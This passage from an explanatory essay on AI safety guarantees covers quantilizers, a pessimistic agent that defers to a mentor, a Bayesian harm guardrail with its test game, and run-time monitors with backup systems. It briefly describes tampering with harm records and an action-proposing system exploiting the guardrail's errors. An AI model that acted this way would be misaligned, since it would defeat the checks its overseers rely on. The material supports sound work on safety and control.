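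The bound also weakens when decisions build on one another. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the managers make each one 1% of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million sequences. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with $t=10$ could cause it once in 1,000, because the factor of 10 applies three times. Choosing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 10, but the result can then be no better than the best tenth of the managers' complete sequences. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when typical trusted actions have very high or very low expected utility.

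### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over its most probable world models, which together cover a share $\beta$ of its belief. Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so it can hand any decision to a trusted human mentor.

To decide whether to let the mentor choose the action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero, so when no plan passes, the agent asks for help instead of switching off.

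They prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. A third theorem limits the chance that the agent itself is the first to cause an event $E$ that has never happened before:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in a world identical to the true one except that all rewards after $E$ are zero. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is.

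The copy predicts everything correctly until $E$ happens, so until then it fits the data as well as the true model does. If the agent includes the copy among the models it considers, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either picks another plan or asks the mentor.

The remaining step is to show that the copy stays among those models. This follows from the fact that Bayesian updating rarely turns sharply against the truth. Let $w_t$ be the probability that the agent gives the true model after $t$ observations, and let $w_t(j)$ and $P_j(z)$ be model $j$'s probability and its prediction for the next observation $z$. By Bayes' rule,

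$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_z P_{\text{true}}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_t(j)P_j(z)}{w_t\,P_{\text{true}}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_t},$$

where the sum runs over observations that are possible in the true world. A nonnegative quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The belief in the truth therefore has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever falling to $\delta$ times its initial level, and until $E$ happens the belief in the copy falls only in the same proportion. The models the agent leaves out have a combined probability below $1-\beta$, so it considers the copy as long as its probability is at least that high.

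The bound can require extreme pessimism. If the copy starts with a probability of one in a billion, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, because the agent's belief in the true world, and therefore in the copy, may rise substantially before the agent takes over.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1, another earns 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

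But the theorem applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. The factory's first record contained only outputs of 5 and 15 units. "Output exceeds 15" is an unprecedented event with a very short description, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not exceed 15 units until the mentor had. The factory's usefulness then depends on how boldly the mentor explores, and the theorem does not limit harm that the mentor causes.

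The true world must also be among the agent's models, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable unless those models are very simple. The guarantee of mentor-level performance has no deadline, so it doesn't rule out a long period of poor results.

### A harm bound over plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar mathematics for a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another system. The guardrail has several theories about the world, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how probable each theory is, can be misleading. If a theory with a probability of 99% predicts no harm and one with a probability of 1% predicts certain harm, the average is only 1%, even if the second theory is true.

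They instead take the highest harm probability over a set of plausible theories. Rank the theories by their current probabilities, $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keep the theory in place $n$ if

$$w_{(n)} \ge \alpha\,\big(w_{(1)} + \dots + w_{(n)}\big).$$

With probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains the first two theories. Let $w_0$ be the initial probability of the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta w_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

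$$\text{true probability of harm} \;\le\; \text{highest probability of harm over the set}$$

for every action at every time. The proof takes one more step from the inequality above. The probability of the true theory stays above $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the sum in the rule is never more than 1, so the true theory always remains in the set.

Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for independent data from one fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem does not determine how many observations are enough.

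Both results assume that the true theory is on the list, and the set may have to be very large. With a million equally likely theories and $\delta = 1\%$, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million. If each day's data favor the truth over a rival by a factor of 1.01, excluding that rival takes about 1,850 days. If a rival differs from the truth only in predicting harm from an action nobody has tried, the data can't rule it out, so the guardrail may block that action forever. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

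They tested the guardrails in a game built to put reward and safety in conflict. A player chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. The game lasts up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends it. The game also ends if the guardrail rejects every action, so it has a safe null action.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to 1 rarely rejected an action, so explosions were frequent. Rewards were higher until early explosions cut too many games short. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories' harm probabilities, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

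There are 1,024 possible strings, so the theorem's guarantee with 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail rejects almost everything. So in this game, the theorem does not give strong protection at the settings that left the player with useful actions.

A guardrail that used the true probabilities of harm also failed when its limit was too high. If the limit allows a 10% chance of harm per action, a player who always takes that much risk sets off an explosion in 93% of 25-step games.

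The guardrail also relies on accurate reports of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the set contains both theories, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the data favor the theory of recorded harm, which is wrong. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the system proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

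### Narrower tasks and monitored operation

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also try to reduce how much the uncertainty set has to cover. A narrow task needs a model of only part of the world, and a system can start with a small range of actions and widen it as data arrive.

Suppose the leaking factory has accurately measured a rate of 2.06 at an output of 15, and engineers know that the rate rises by at most 0.01 per extra unit of output. The robust plan is 42.8 units. At that output, the factory measures a rate of 2.17, which allows it to produce 45.5 units. Another measurement raises this to 45.8, almost exactly the legal maximum output. The new measurements let the factory produce 3 more units than the first measurement alone would allow, without ever breaking the limit. The method depends on the 0.01 bound being correct and on the rate not jumping between measurements.

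Run-time monitoring can recover output in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that reacts only when observations contradict the model. A stricter monitor switches to the backup system while the backup can still keep everything within limits.

For example, a factory's waste tank holds 100 cubic meters, and each hour of operation adds at most 10. Without a gauge, the factory can safely run for only 10 hours. With an hourly reading and a shutdown that takes an hour, it can start another normal hour whenever the tank contains at most 80, because that hour and the shutdown add at most 20. The factory can then run for 22 hours, including the shutdown, if each hour adds 4, and it still stops in time if each hour adds 10.

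The worst-case guarantee is the same as before, and the extra output comes from responding to favorable readings. But the guarantee also requires an accurate gauge and a reliable shutdown. If shutting down took five hours instead of one, the factory could run for only 16 hours. A slow or untested backup therefore reduces output as well as safety, and a system with no safe fallback benefits little from this kind of monitoring.

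The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The program planned to build a "gatekeeper" that approves another AI system's actions only with a quantitative guarantee relative to a world model. It also aimed to show that such systems could be economically valuable in applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

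Such a demonstration should compare the verified plan with current practice rather than with the nominal optimum. Grid operators already commonly plan so that the network stays within its limits if any single major component fails, which is a form of robust optimization with a budget of one failure. A verified plan could therefore be useful even at a considerable price of robustness, if it needed less reserve capacity than operators hold today or protected against more failures at the same cost.
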